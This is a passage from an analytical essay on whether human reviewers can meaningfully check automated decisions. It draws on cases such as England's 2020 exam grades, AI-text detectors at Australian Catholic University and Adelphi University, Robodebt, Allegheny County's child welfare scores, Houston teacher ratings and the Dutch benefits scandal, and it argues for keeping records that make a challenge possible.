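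These arguments justify controls on overrides, but they don't show that a calculated grade was right for a particular student. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, its predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of the 55 A levels. The test excluded the schools with the fewest entries, and it counted a predicted B as accurate for a student who deserved an A. Matching grades to a school's past results makes large errors less common on average, but it is most likely to give the wrong grade to students whose results differ most from those past results.

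A system can protect consistency and still allow exceptions. A school could nominate a student whose record does not fit the pattern, and someone outside the school could decide the case on evidence. The appeal route for unusually able students came close to this, but it began only after results were out, when universities were already making decisions. Exam boards could have looked for such cases in advance, for example by reviewing every entry where the calculated grade was at least two grades below the teacher's. At A level, that would have been about 25,000 entries, or 3.5%, including the physics student who dropped from an A\* to a B.

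The August reversal gave up consistency almost entirely. It restored the grades of students the model had treated unfairly, but also every estimate that had been too generous. Taylor later wrote in Ofqual's statement to the Education Select Committee that, with hindsight, the policy could probably never have succeeded. Neither the prospect of an appeal nor the chance to sit an autumn exam had made up for students' sense of unfairness.

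### When an override is allowed but difficult

Staff in most public services have more formal power than teachers in England had in 2020. They can usually reject what the software recommends, but they may not do so if rejecting a recommendation takes more work or feels riskier than accepting it.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, the software gave each piece of information a score from 0 to 8 and chose the profile from the total. Some of the information came from an interview with a clerk, who entered the answers on a computer. According to HIIG, a German research institute, even questions that sounded open had a fixed list of answers. The one about the main obstacle to returning to work, for example, had 22. About 2% of people were in the first profile,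 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help. Clerks could reportedly change a profile but rarely did. The low override rate alone doesn't show why, but general confidence in the software is an unlikely explanation. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change.

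A clerk who thought a profile was wrong might have been too busy to change it or worried about having to justify the change to a manager. Some clerks may also have thought a numerical score was more objective than their own impression. Clerks also entered the interview answers, so they could in principle have picked one that led to a different score, and the statistics would not have counted this as an override.

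Unemployed people could do little to make up for the clerks' reluctance. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation that studied statistics from 100 job centres, called for a right to appeal against the assigned category. Some people did complain about their profiles under administrative law, according to AlgorithmWatch, and the human rights commissioner took the system to Poland's Constitutional Court. The commissioner mainly objected that parliament had not set out in law which data the tool could use.

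The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next in a case. It is separate from the tool that rated visa applications red, amber or green. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials that describe recommendations on deportation, immigration bail conditions, and cases under the scheme for EU citizens living in the UK. According to the group, officials must explain why if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. EIN, citing the Guardian's reporting on the same materials, adds that a rejection also involves ticking boxes about the reasons.

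The Home Office, by contrast, told the ICO that IPIC applies business rules, provides only recommendations and is not an automated decision-making tool. Staff can accept or reject each recommendation, and there are no targets for how many they accept. Both accounts can be true, because officials may be free to reject a recommendation and still find it much easier to accept one.

Even a small difference in effort adds up over many cases. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes ten seconds and rejecting it takes three minutes. An official who doubts 20 recommendations would need an hour to reject them all, but just over three minutes to accept them. An official with a long list of cases might reject only the recommendations that seem clearly wrong. In IPIC, accepting means agreeing that the immigration action is appropriate, so the quicker choice leads to action against the person.

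Asking officials to explain why they rejected a recommendation discourages arbitrary decisions and can reveal faults in the tool. But a wrongly accepted recommendation can do just as much harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for a reason in both cases, though this would slow down every case and might produce a lot of copied text. The Home Office could also ask for longer reasons only where a decision would seriously affect someone, whether or not the official agreed with the tool. *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) describes Privacy International's August 2025 complaint to the data protection regulator about IPIC and a second tool.

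### Who gets the blame

Fear of blame can discourage overrides even when they take no extra effort. A reviewer who wrongly overrules the software has made a visible personal choice, while one who accepts a wrong result can at least say that the system recommended it.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the machine's result is wrong, and expects three times as much blame for a mistaken override as for a mistaken acceptance. If a mistaken acceptance costs the reviewer one unit of blame, the expected costs are:

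- accepting the result: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7;
- overriding it: 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

The reviewer is safer accepting a result that is probably wrong, because under these penalties overriding becomes safer only when the reviewer is more than 75% sure of the error. Better training might not help, since this reviewer has already noticed the likely error. Reducing the penalty for reasonable but mistaken overrides would help more, as would holding reviewers accountable for the errors they accept.

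Accepting the machine's result may not protect the reviewer either. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people may wrongly hold a human responsible for an automated system's behaviour when that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (Elish, quoted in Memex's *Moral crumple zones*). Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents and their media coverage. The Memex column's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car.

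Promising a human in the loop can make this misplacement of blame more likely. If an institution tells people that a human can always overrule the software, they will ask why the human did not step in. The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* contrasts that promise with the more complicated way people and machines share control in practice. For example, if a university requires a lecturer to approve 300 machine marks in an afternoon, the lecturer's name is on every mark. A student with a wrong mark will probably blame the lecturer, although the university chose the software and set the deadline.

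Elish's argument is harder to apply to marking than to a plane crash, because marking errors are small and frequent, few attract publicity, and a lecturer may have had a real chance to correct them. The argument does not excuse a reviewer who had the time, knowledge and power to correct a mistake but signed without looking. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility would lead to the same judgement.

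England's 2020 appeal rules put teachers at some risk. A student unhappy with a calculated grade could not appeal against it, but could accuse the school of bias or malpractice in its estimate or ranking. Ofqual warned in its guide that a finding of malpractice could have serious consequences for the teacher. The only complaint students could take to an exam board themselves was about their teachers' conduct, even when the model had lowered the grade.

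Much of the blame eventually went to the institutions. Ofqual and the education secretary apologised, and Parliament questioned Ofqual about who had made the decisions. Taylor told the committee that the education secretary had decided to use statistical standardisation and had directed Ofqual to carry it out, but that Ofqual could have refused. The model's effects were unusually visible because hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could ask their schools what grades the teachers had submitted. A reviewer who approves a single doubtful mark has no large group of affected students to show that the fault lies in the system.

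## What evidence can the reviewer set against the machine's output?

A reviewer with the power to overrule a result still needs a reason to think it is wrong, and the result itself rarely provides one. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a paramedic student at Australian Catholic University whose essay an AI-text detector rated 84% AI-written. When the student asked the university for more evidence, they received the same essay without the detector's highlighting.

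A reviewer can test a detector's score only against evidence that would differ if the score were wrong. The passages the detector highlights come from the same calculation as the score, so they do not support it independently. Running the detector again will usually give the same result. Rereading the essay seldom settles who wrote it, and a reviewer who already knows the score may start to notice phrases that fit it.

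### Three kinds of evidence that justify a reversal

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) asks what evidence should lead an institution, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. It uses those standards because most disputes never reach a court and the two sides have to negotiate.

A decision can fail those standards by getting the facts wrong, as when a university punishes a student who did not cheat, or by not following from the information the university used. For example, a university may have a policy of accusing a student only if the probability of cheating, given the submitted text, is above 95%. If the text supports a probability of only 60%, the accusation breaks the policy even if the student did cheat. A university that always follows the policy will still accuse some innocent students, because it has accepted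 a risk of up to 5% in each case.

Equally good models that disagree are one kind of evidence for a reversal. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that are about as accurate overall but disagree about individual cases. Suppose a developer trains ten detectors by the same procedure, and seven flag an essay while three clear it. If the text justifies a flag, three of the ten are wrong about it, and if it does not, seven are. A detector picked at random from the ten therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this essay. In general:

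*chance of a wrong verdict ≥ the smaller of (share of models that flag, share of models that clear)*

This is only a minimum, because if all ten agree, the formula gives zero, but they could still share a fault. The university could also reply that it has good reason to trust its own detector more than the others. Freiesleben and colleagues want whoever assembles the models to pick them at random and without regard to the individual's data. Otherwise a student could try one detector after another and report only those that gave the result they wanted.

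Wrong input data are another ground for reversal. If correcting the data would change the result, the institution can keep its decision only by doubting its own model. A bank might have attached a court judgment to the file of someone else with the same name. In a misconduct case, the university might have scanned the wrong file, or included a template that the lecturer had told everyone to use. People can find such errors only if they can see the data about them, and Freiesleben and colleagues would also let them run the model on corrected data. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) similarly proposes a limited number of queries. The drawback with AI-text detectors is that a student who did use AI could use the queries to look for a wording that passes.

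The last kind of evidence is facts that the score did not take into account and that outweigh it. The student can accept that the detector did as well as anyone could with the text alone, and still add information it did not have. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student who shows a professor drafts, handwritten notes or a version history. Disagreement between models or errors in the data show that the accusation does not follow from the text, while drafts are evidence of whether the student cheated.

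Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision maker who makes the best use of additional information makes, on average, no more wrong decisions than one who ignores it. The proof assumes that the decision maker knows exactly how much the new information changes the probabilities. No misconduct panel knows how many cheats can produce a convincing set of drafts, so it has to guess, and the student has to argue for a favourable guess. The account also works best when both sides want to establish the truth. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open what should happen when the two sides' interests conflict, as they often do at a misconduct hearing.

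### Why an explanation of the score is not enough

European law sometimes entitles people to an explanation of how the software reached its result. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such an explanation usually cannot replace this evidence, because common explanation methods show only that the model makes an error *somewhere* near the case in question.

Their examples concern loans. A model they trained on German credit data rejected an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. These results seem inconsistent, because a larger loan should be harder to get, but they do not show that the applicant should have had the smaller loan. The model might have been right to reject that request and wrong about the larger one.

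An explanation can show that a cheating detector is inconsistent without showing that it was wrong to flag the student's essay. Suppose a detector flags an essay as AI-written, and an explanation shows that changing one "however" to "but" would have cleared it. The student reasonably objects that one word cannot determine who wrote an essay, so both versions should get the same verdict. If that is right, the detector is wrong about one of the versions, but it may be the altered one. Suppose the university flags any essay given more than a 50% probability of AI use, and the evidence in either version supports a probability of 70%. If the detector gives the submitted version 55% and the altered one 45%, the flag on the student's essay is justified, and the detector's mistake is to clear the altered version.

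Other methods have similar limits. LIME estimates which features of a case push the score up or down. If it showed that spelling mistakes *raised* a detector's AI score, a reviewer would have good reason to distrust the detector. But the error might only have moved the score from 80% to 90%, and the work would have been flagged either way. Another method, Anchors, looks for features that almost guarantee a verdict, such as a set of stock phrases. A reviewer may know that honest students use those phrases too, but this student might not be one of them.

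Explanations can still help a reviewer decide where to look, but they are less useful for finding errors in data or computation. Huang and Grote make this point about "you would have passed if" explanations. For example, a student who is told that a differently worded essay would have passed is unlikely to learn from this that the university scanned another student's essay by mistake.

### How many flagged students are innocent?

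Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector, and AI wrote 100 of them. The detector catches 80% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. (These rates are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the essay | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| The student wrote the essay | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Of the 98 students the detector flags, 18 are innocent, or about 18%. This is much higher than the 2% false alarm rate because that rate is the share of honest essays flagged, and there are far more honest essays than AI-written ones. If AI had written only 20 of the essays, the detector would flag 16 of them and about 20 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged students would be innocent.

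A reviewer therefore needs to know how common AI use is, and the available figures often come from detectors. Jha (2026), in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, reports an estimate by Turnitin, whose software many universities use, that 10% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 were more than 80% AI-written. That matches the invented figure of 100 in 1,000, but it depends on Turnitin's own detector being right. The estimate could also be accurate while many individual flags were wrong. In the example, the detector flags 98 essays when AI wrote 100, but the totals are close only because the 18 false alarms nearly cancel out the 20 AI-written essays it missed.

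False alarms may also be more common for some groups of students than for others. Suppose students writing in a second language wrote 200 of the 900 honest essays, and the detector wrongly flags 6% of those but under 1% of the rest. The total is still 18 false alarms, but 12 of them are for second-language students, who wrote less than a quarter of the honest essays. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) refers to a substantial body of research showing that detectors may be less reliable for non-native speakers. A panel that knows only the overall rate would put too much trust in a flag on a second-language student's essay.

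A second flag on the same student is weaker evidence than it looks, because a detector that mistakes someone's normal style for AI may do so every time. One student who complained to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, had already been cleared after another essay was flagged.

Outsiders struggle to learn the outcomes of a detector's flags at a particular university. ICO's *Anglia Ruskin University Higher Education Corporation* (2026) allowed the university to withhold, as commercially sensitive, information about investigations that cited a named detector.

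### What happened at ACU and Adelphi

ACU recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them concerning AI, according to internal documents described by Bergin. The university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But emails and documents obtained by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, suggest that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

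The share of dismissed cases is not the detector's error rate. It includes referrals unrelated to AI, and some students whose cases were dismissed may have cheated without leaving enough proof. Some of the findings against students may also have been wrong. A dismissal could also come too late to prevent harm. A nursing student waited six months for ACU to clear her, while her transcript read "results withheld", and she believes this helped cost her a graduate job. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) describes a similar move away from detectors in the United States.

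The case of Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, shows how an accusation can pass through several reviewers without a real review. In November 2024, Newby's history professor gave an essay a zero and reported it for AI use after Turnitin's detector scored it at 100%. Newby denied the accusation, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both put the chance of AI use at 0%. The university's academic integrity officer then notified Newby that the professor had found him responsible. The professor, surprised, wrote to Newby that he had expected the officer's team to examine the file and "make their own decision". Newby appealed to the same officer, who refused the appeal, saying a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

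In January 2026, the court in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) annulled the finding and ordered the university to remove it from Newby's record. The judge held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, that the officer had failed to consider the other detectors' results, and that an appeal to the person who had made the decision was not meaningful. The university had also not given Newby the adviser its code promised. The court did not decide whether he had used AI.

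The three detectors are an everyday but weak example of equally good models that disagree, because nobody had shown that they were equally accurate and Newby's parents had chosen which ones to run. The detectors' results make a score of 100% look much less certain. That was reason enough for the officer to look for other evidence, though it does not prove that Newby wrote the essay.

### What drafts, version histories and interviews can prove

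Under the OIA's guidance, universities should look for that evidence themselves. According to the OIA's *Casework note*, the university must prove that the student broke the rules, and the student does not have to disprove it. The university should weigh a detector's result against other information, and it decides whether misconduct is more likely than not (the balance of probability).

That standard alone gives innocent students limited protection. In the example of 1,000 essays, a flagged essay is 82% likely to be AI-written, so a panel that knew the rates could find against all 98 students on the flag alone. Suppose instead that the panel asks for version histories, which record how a document changed as someone typed it. Of the flagged students, 12 of the 18 innocent ones can produce a convincing history, and so can eight of the 80 who used AI. (These figures are invented too.)

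| Flagged students | Innocent | Used AI | Share innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 80 | 18% |
| With a convincing version history | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Without one | 6 | 72 | 8% |

If the panel clears everyone with a convincing history, it punishes six innocent students instead of 18, but it also lets off eight guilty ones. Those six may have written by hand, worked offline or not saved anything. A missing history is therefore some evidence against a student, but a panel that treated it as proof would punish innocent students who work in these ways.

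The value of a history also depends on how hard it is to fake. A student can retype an AI's essay slowly, or ask the AI for a rough draft and some notes first. If half of the 80 learned to do this convincingly, only 23% of the students with histories would be innocent, and a history would be of very little use to the panel. A suspicious history can also mislead, because a thousand words that appear in a document all at once might have come from a chatbot or from the student's other laptop. The OIA recommends that universities explain what they think such data show and let the student respond.

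One complaint about alleged AI use, summarised in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (July 2025), came from an autistic student who had supplied details of planning and notes for an essay. The panel had not relied only on the detector. It had also read the essay and compared it with the student's other work. But it had not properly considered the planning evidence, and it had not shown the student all the work it used for comparison. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university found no misconduct when it reconsidered the case.

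Invented references are stronger evidence than a detector's score, because a reviewer can check whether a source exists. In another of the complaints, a postgraduate's essay contained references that appeared to be fabricated. The student blamed poor record-keeping and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The OIA did not say whether the student's explanation was right. It was concerned that the university had not explained why it found the student's evidence unpersuasive, and the university agreed to reconsider the case. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that a court upheld a student's dismissal in a case that also involved fabricated references.

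A student who cannot explain their own argument in a viva, an oral examination about submitted work, gives the panel a reason for suspicion. But students may forget much of what they wrote themselves, or study AI-written work carefully enough to explain it. One university held a viva long after an international student had submitted the work, and found misconduct based on the viva alone. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, partly because the questions tested subject knowledge and gave the student no chance to explain how they had done the assignment.

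An admission is usually the best evidence an interview can produce. In one case, a student told examiners in a viva that AI had helped with a dissertation, and the OIA rejected the student's complaint. But a panel can mistake what a student says for an admission. In another case, the university recorded that a student had confessed to using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed that the student had described using Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language. The OIA partly upheld that complaint, noting that the university had ignored its own rule about asking for drafts and had not considered whether the detector was less reliable for non-native speakers. It did find the university's decision reasonable on a separate point, that the student had received too much help from another person.

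These mistakes could become more common because universities are relying more on what students say. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) examined the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities and found that they increasingly depend on declarations, vivas and admissions.

The OIA's cases do not show how often universities get these decisions wrong, since few students complain to it and it chose which cases to publish. Results elsewhere also vary. Wallace (2026) reports, in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed against an F for alleged AI use. Brown (2026) reports, in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, that a court in Minnesota upheld a student's expulsion over an exam. Faculty had said the answers showed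 signs of AI use, and the court found substantial evidence for the university's decision.

Asking for alternative evidence can also turn into asking students to prove their innocence. ACU's integrity officers requested handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. The paramedic student supplied dozens of pages, while the university relied on one report from the detector.

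### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency made similar demands of hundreds of thousands of people. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, it compared annual earnings in tax records with the earnings benefit recipients had declared. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods. If a recipient did not supply the missing details, the agency could divide the total evenly across the fortnights and claim back any benefit that the averaged income did not justify.

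A simplified example shows what went wrong. Suppose the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and the agency deducts 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100:

*benefit = 600 − 0.5 × (income − 100)*

Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. They then lose their job, earn nothing for the other 13 fortnights and correctly receive $600 in each. Their annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight.

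| For each fortnight out of work | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the person appears to owe $5,850, although they owe nothing. Averaging would have been harmless for someone who actually earned $1,000 every fortnight, but it produced false debts for people with irregular work, who are also especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

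In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, the fault was wrong input data. A reviewer could have repeated the calculation and checked the $26,000 against the tax record without finding a mistake. Only evidence about particular fortnights, such as payslips or bank statements, could have revealed the error.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the agency had largely stopped looking for that evidence. Its staff had previously investigated mismatches and could require employers to provide pay records. Under Robodebt, the agency left recipients to explain the mismatches, sometimes for work done years earlier. People who had lost their payslips, or had never received the agency's letter, could end up with a debt because they had not disproved it. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal",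 and regarded the removal of human involvement as a key cause of the harm.

The law had never put the burden on recipients. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone was not enough to establish a debt. When the court approved a settlement in June 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A person approving each debt letter would have prevented few of these claims unless they had also obtained the fortnightly income figures.

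### Call screeners who could see the original records

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had access to better information than the software used. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used public records to predict whether a child would be taken into care or become the subject of another report. It displayed a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for being taken into care was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

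The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had sometimes shown workers the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* used this fault to study how people respond to real errors. The researchers recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. They analysed 11,802 reports, leaving out those in which the workers had no choice about whether to investigate.

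Workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. The gap between correctly and incorrectly labelled cases was wider than nine points, because the 66% includes the incorrect ones. Scores that were too low influenced workers even less. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others.

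The researchers think that access to other information was a key reason. Workers knew what the caller had said, and they could look up the original records, where the entries that the tool had read as zero were still correct. A worker who had seen a worrying history in those records had a reason to investigate whatever the score was, even without noticing that it was wrong. But workers also paid some attention to the tool. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, they investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards.

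The result is encouraging but limited. Workers still investigated most of the cases that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory. Except at the top of the scale, they showed little sign of discounting scores that were too high, perhaps because missing a child in danger seemed worse than making an unnecessary visit. Many of the errors were small. The study also does not prove that access to the records made the difference, because every worker had it and there was no comparison group that saw only the score.

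The study also measured errors against the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction. The outcomes of the investigations give some support to the workers' judgement. Where the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, more than half of the investigations led to services for the family, compared with 15% for other cases in that range. Nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the families that workers decided not to visit.

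The workers could still check the score against the records, because the fault affected only the tool. Errors in the records could have misled the tool and the workers in the same way. The tool displayed only a score, without the data behind it. The researchers suggest that showing those data might have helped workers discover the fault, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records.

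Experience may have mattered as much as access. These workers had learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and the researchers could not say whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would do as well.

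## What records does a challenge need?

Researchers could measure the faults in Allegheny County's risk scores because the county still had the scores its workers had seen and the data needed to recalculate them. Without those records, nobody could have known which scores were wrong or how workers had responded to them. A challenge to an automated mark needs similar records, and the institution has to start keeping them before it knows which students will object.

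### Six things to keep

To reconstruct a mark, someone needs to know what went into the software, what came out and what the reviewer did with it.

| Record | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
| The student's work or other input data, as the software received it | Whether the software read the wrong file or misread a page |
| The marking criteria, including any instructions to the model | Whether it applied the right standard |
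| The model's version and settings | Whether a later test uses the same system |
| The full output, including comments and any confidence score | What result the student is challenging |
| What the reviewer saw, and when | Whether the reviewer read the work, and whether they saw the machine's mark first |
| The reviewer's decision and reasons | Whether the reviewer judged the work or only approved the mark |

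The input kept on record should be the copy that the software processed. If a crossing-out is clear on paper but faint in the scan, a reviewer can see from the paper that the mark is wrong but needs the scan to find out why.

The last two records are the easiest to neglect, because the software does not need them to produce a mark. Suppose a university's system shows only that a reviewer approved a 62. The reviewer may have read the essay and chosen 62 independently, or may have looked only at the machine's mark and clicked to approve it. If the system also shows that the reviewer opened the 1,500-word essay at 10:02:10 and approved the mark at 10:02:18, the reviewer cannot have read it all in that time. A gap of ten minutes would not prove that the reviewer did read it, since they might have been doing something else.

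### When the same essay can get two marks

A rule-based marking engine normally gives the same answer the same mark every time, so an institution that has kept the answer and the program can recover a lost result by running the program again. A generative model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may mark the same essay differently on two runs. In OpRaise's test, GPT-5.4 repeated its earlier mark only 84% of the time. The supplier may also have changed the model between runs.

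Suppose a university's model gives an essay 58 in June and 61 when the university runs it again in September. The difference might come from chance, a new version of the model or a change in the instructions. If the university kept the June version, it could run the essay through it 20 times. If 18 of the runs gave 61, the student would have good reason to say that the 58 was bad luck. If 18 gave 58, the June mark was typical of that model, though it could still be wrong. The university would also need a record of the June output to be sure what it was comparing.

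Asking the model in September why it gave the essay 58 does not show what produced the mark, because the model has no memory of the June run and writes a new explanation based on the essay, the mark and the question. It could probably defend a 68 just as fluently. Comments from June are better evidence because the reviewer may have relied on them, but they may not show what produced the mark either. A language model writes its text in order, so if it gave the mark before the comments, the comments cannot have influenced the mark.

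A reviewer who approved hundreds of marks in June may not remember a particular one in September, and will tend to look for reasons to support it. A short note the reviewer wrote when approving the mark is therefore more useful than a careful letter written after the student complains.

### Scores that Houston's teachers could not check

A dispute over teachers' jobs in Texas shows what can happen when nobody outside the supplier has the necessary records. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated many teachers partly on a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much they had contributed to their students' progress in standardised tests. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes the method. A private company, SAS, compared the average progress of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided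 the result by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty:

*teacher's index = progress score ÷ standard error*

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. With a standard error of 2, for example, a progress score of −3.98 gives an index of −1.99 and the second-lowest category, while a score of −4.02 gives −2.01 and the lowest. A tiny mistake could change a teacher's category, which mattered because the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

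Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. They did not get the software, or the full test results for their own students and for the students across the state with whom SAS compared those students. SAS treated its software as a trade secret, and Education Week (2017) reported that the district could not see how the company calculated the scores either. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores and that a teacher could not reproduce one. The teachers' expert witness also failed to reproduce a score, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

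Even if someone had found a mistake, the district would not have corrected it promptly. It told teachers that changing one person's information would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which could alter everyone else's results. The judge concluded that the accuracy of each score depended on the accuracy of all the others. England's 2020 exam grades also depended on one another. An institution that uses such scores has to keep the whole group's records, because one person's file is not enough to repeat the calculation.

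In May 2017, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled that the teachers were entitled to test the accuracy of their scores. The judge compared them with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test. An appeals court had overturned those dismissals because the controllers' urine samples no longer existed and could not be tested independently. The Texas court did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets. The judge wrote that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it and leave the trade secrets alone.

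The district had also argued that the score was only one factor, which the officer at a dismissal hearing could ignore. The judge did not believe that an officer would freely disregard the number the district used to identify ineffective teachers. Review by a hearing officer therefore did not make up for a score that nobody could check.

The judge ruled narrowly, refusing to dismiss the due process claim before trial but rejecting the teachers' other claims, including the claim that using the scores was irrational. The law allows governments to use "blunt tools", so the court did not have to decide whether the scores were accurate. The due process claim depended on the teachers' legal right to their jobs, and a student contesting a mark would first have to show that a comparable right was at stake.

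The case was settled in October 2017, before trial. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel to discuss teacher appraisal and pay $237,000 towards legal costs. Ravitch (2017), in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, quotes the union's view that the settlement ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

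### What Dutch officials and parents could see

Houston's teachers knew they had a score, unlike people who claimed childcare and rent benefits in the Netherlands. Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a model to choose which of these claims officials should check by hand. The model gave each claim a risk score between 0 and 1 by comparing it with earlier correct and incorrect claims on several dozen indicators, including the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

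Officials decided every case the model selected, but the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found in 2020 that they could not see which indicators had produced a score. The tax authority had written that the official handling a case did not know why the system had selected it. An official could still check the claim against the legal requirements, and not knowing the reason may have kept some officials from anchoring on it. But nobody could notice when a flag rested on an irrelevant fact, such as the applicant's nationality.

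Parents saw even less. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they did not know an algorithm had selected them and received neither their scores nor the risk factors. The authority often refused to show them their files, and parents accused of fraud went years without learning what they had supposedly done wrong. Human review also removed a safeguard from the people who most needed it. Amnesty points out that the GDPR right to information about an algorithm's logic covered people whose claims the system had approved automatically, but not those whose claims it had sent to an official.

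The model was only one part of the scandal that led the Dutch cabinet to resign in January 2021. Officials also applied very strict rules, under which a missing signature could lead to a demand for a large repayment. The benefits agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024), found that the model had selected almost 93,000 claims and that officials had reduced or stopped 60–70% of them. About 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people involved are officially recognised as victims of the scandal.

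The agency's staff examined 1,200 files that the model had selected and 1,200 from other checks. They found no sign that officials had treated the model's cases more harshly, but they compared only the procedures and did not reconsider whether any decision was right. The surviving records show that, in the sample of childcare claims from the model, 221 applicants had not fully answered a letter asking for information, and only 71 of them got a reminder. By law, the agency had to send a reminder before it could stop a payment.

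About 95% of the model's files in the sample contained a report of what the official had done. The records of how the model selected claims were much worse. Dienst Toeslagen did not judge whether the model had been right to select a claim, and it referred to an earlier analysis of why nobody could reconstruct the selections. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) had presented that analysis to parliament. For 2014, the ministry could find the work orders but could no longer retrieve the scores for the individual indicators.

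In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament, the responsible minister explained that the model kept recalculating which indicators and thresholds worked best as staff added new examples. One saved copy would not have been enough, because a parent would need the version from the month when the model selected their claim. An earlier letter to the Tweede Kamer (2021) had explained that the model was a computer application that the ministry could not simply turn into readable documents. An institution that expects challenges should therefore save a readable summary of each version while the system is running.

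### Stewart's survey of 168 cases

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) looked for a connection between access to evidence and the outcome of challenges to algorithmic decisions. The survey covers 168 cases from 2012 to 2025, in areas such as employment, housing, credit and public benefits. Challengers had "full" access if they obtained the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. "Partial" access meant they saw outputs or could infer patterns from them.

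| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

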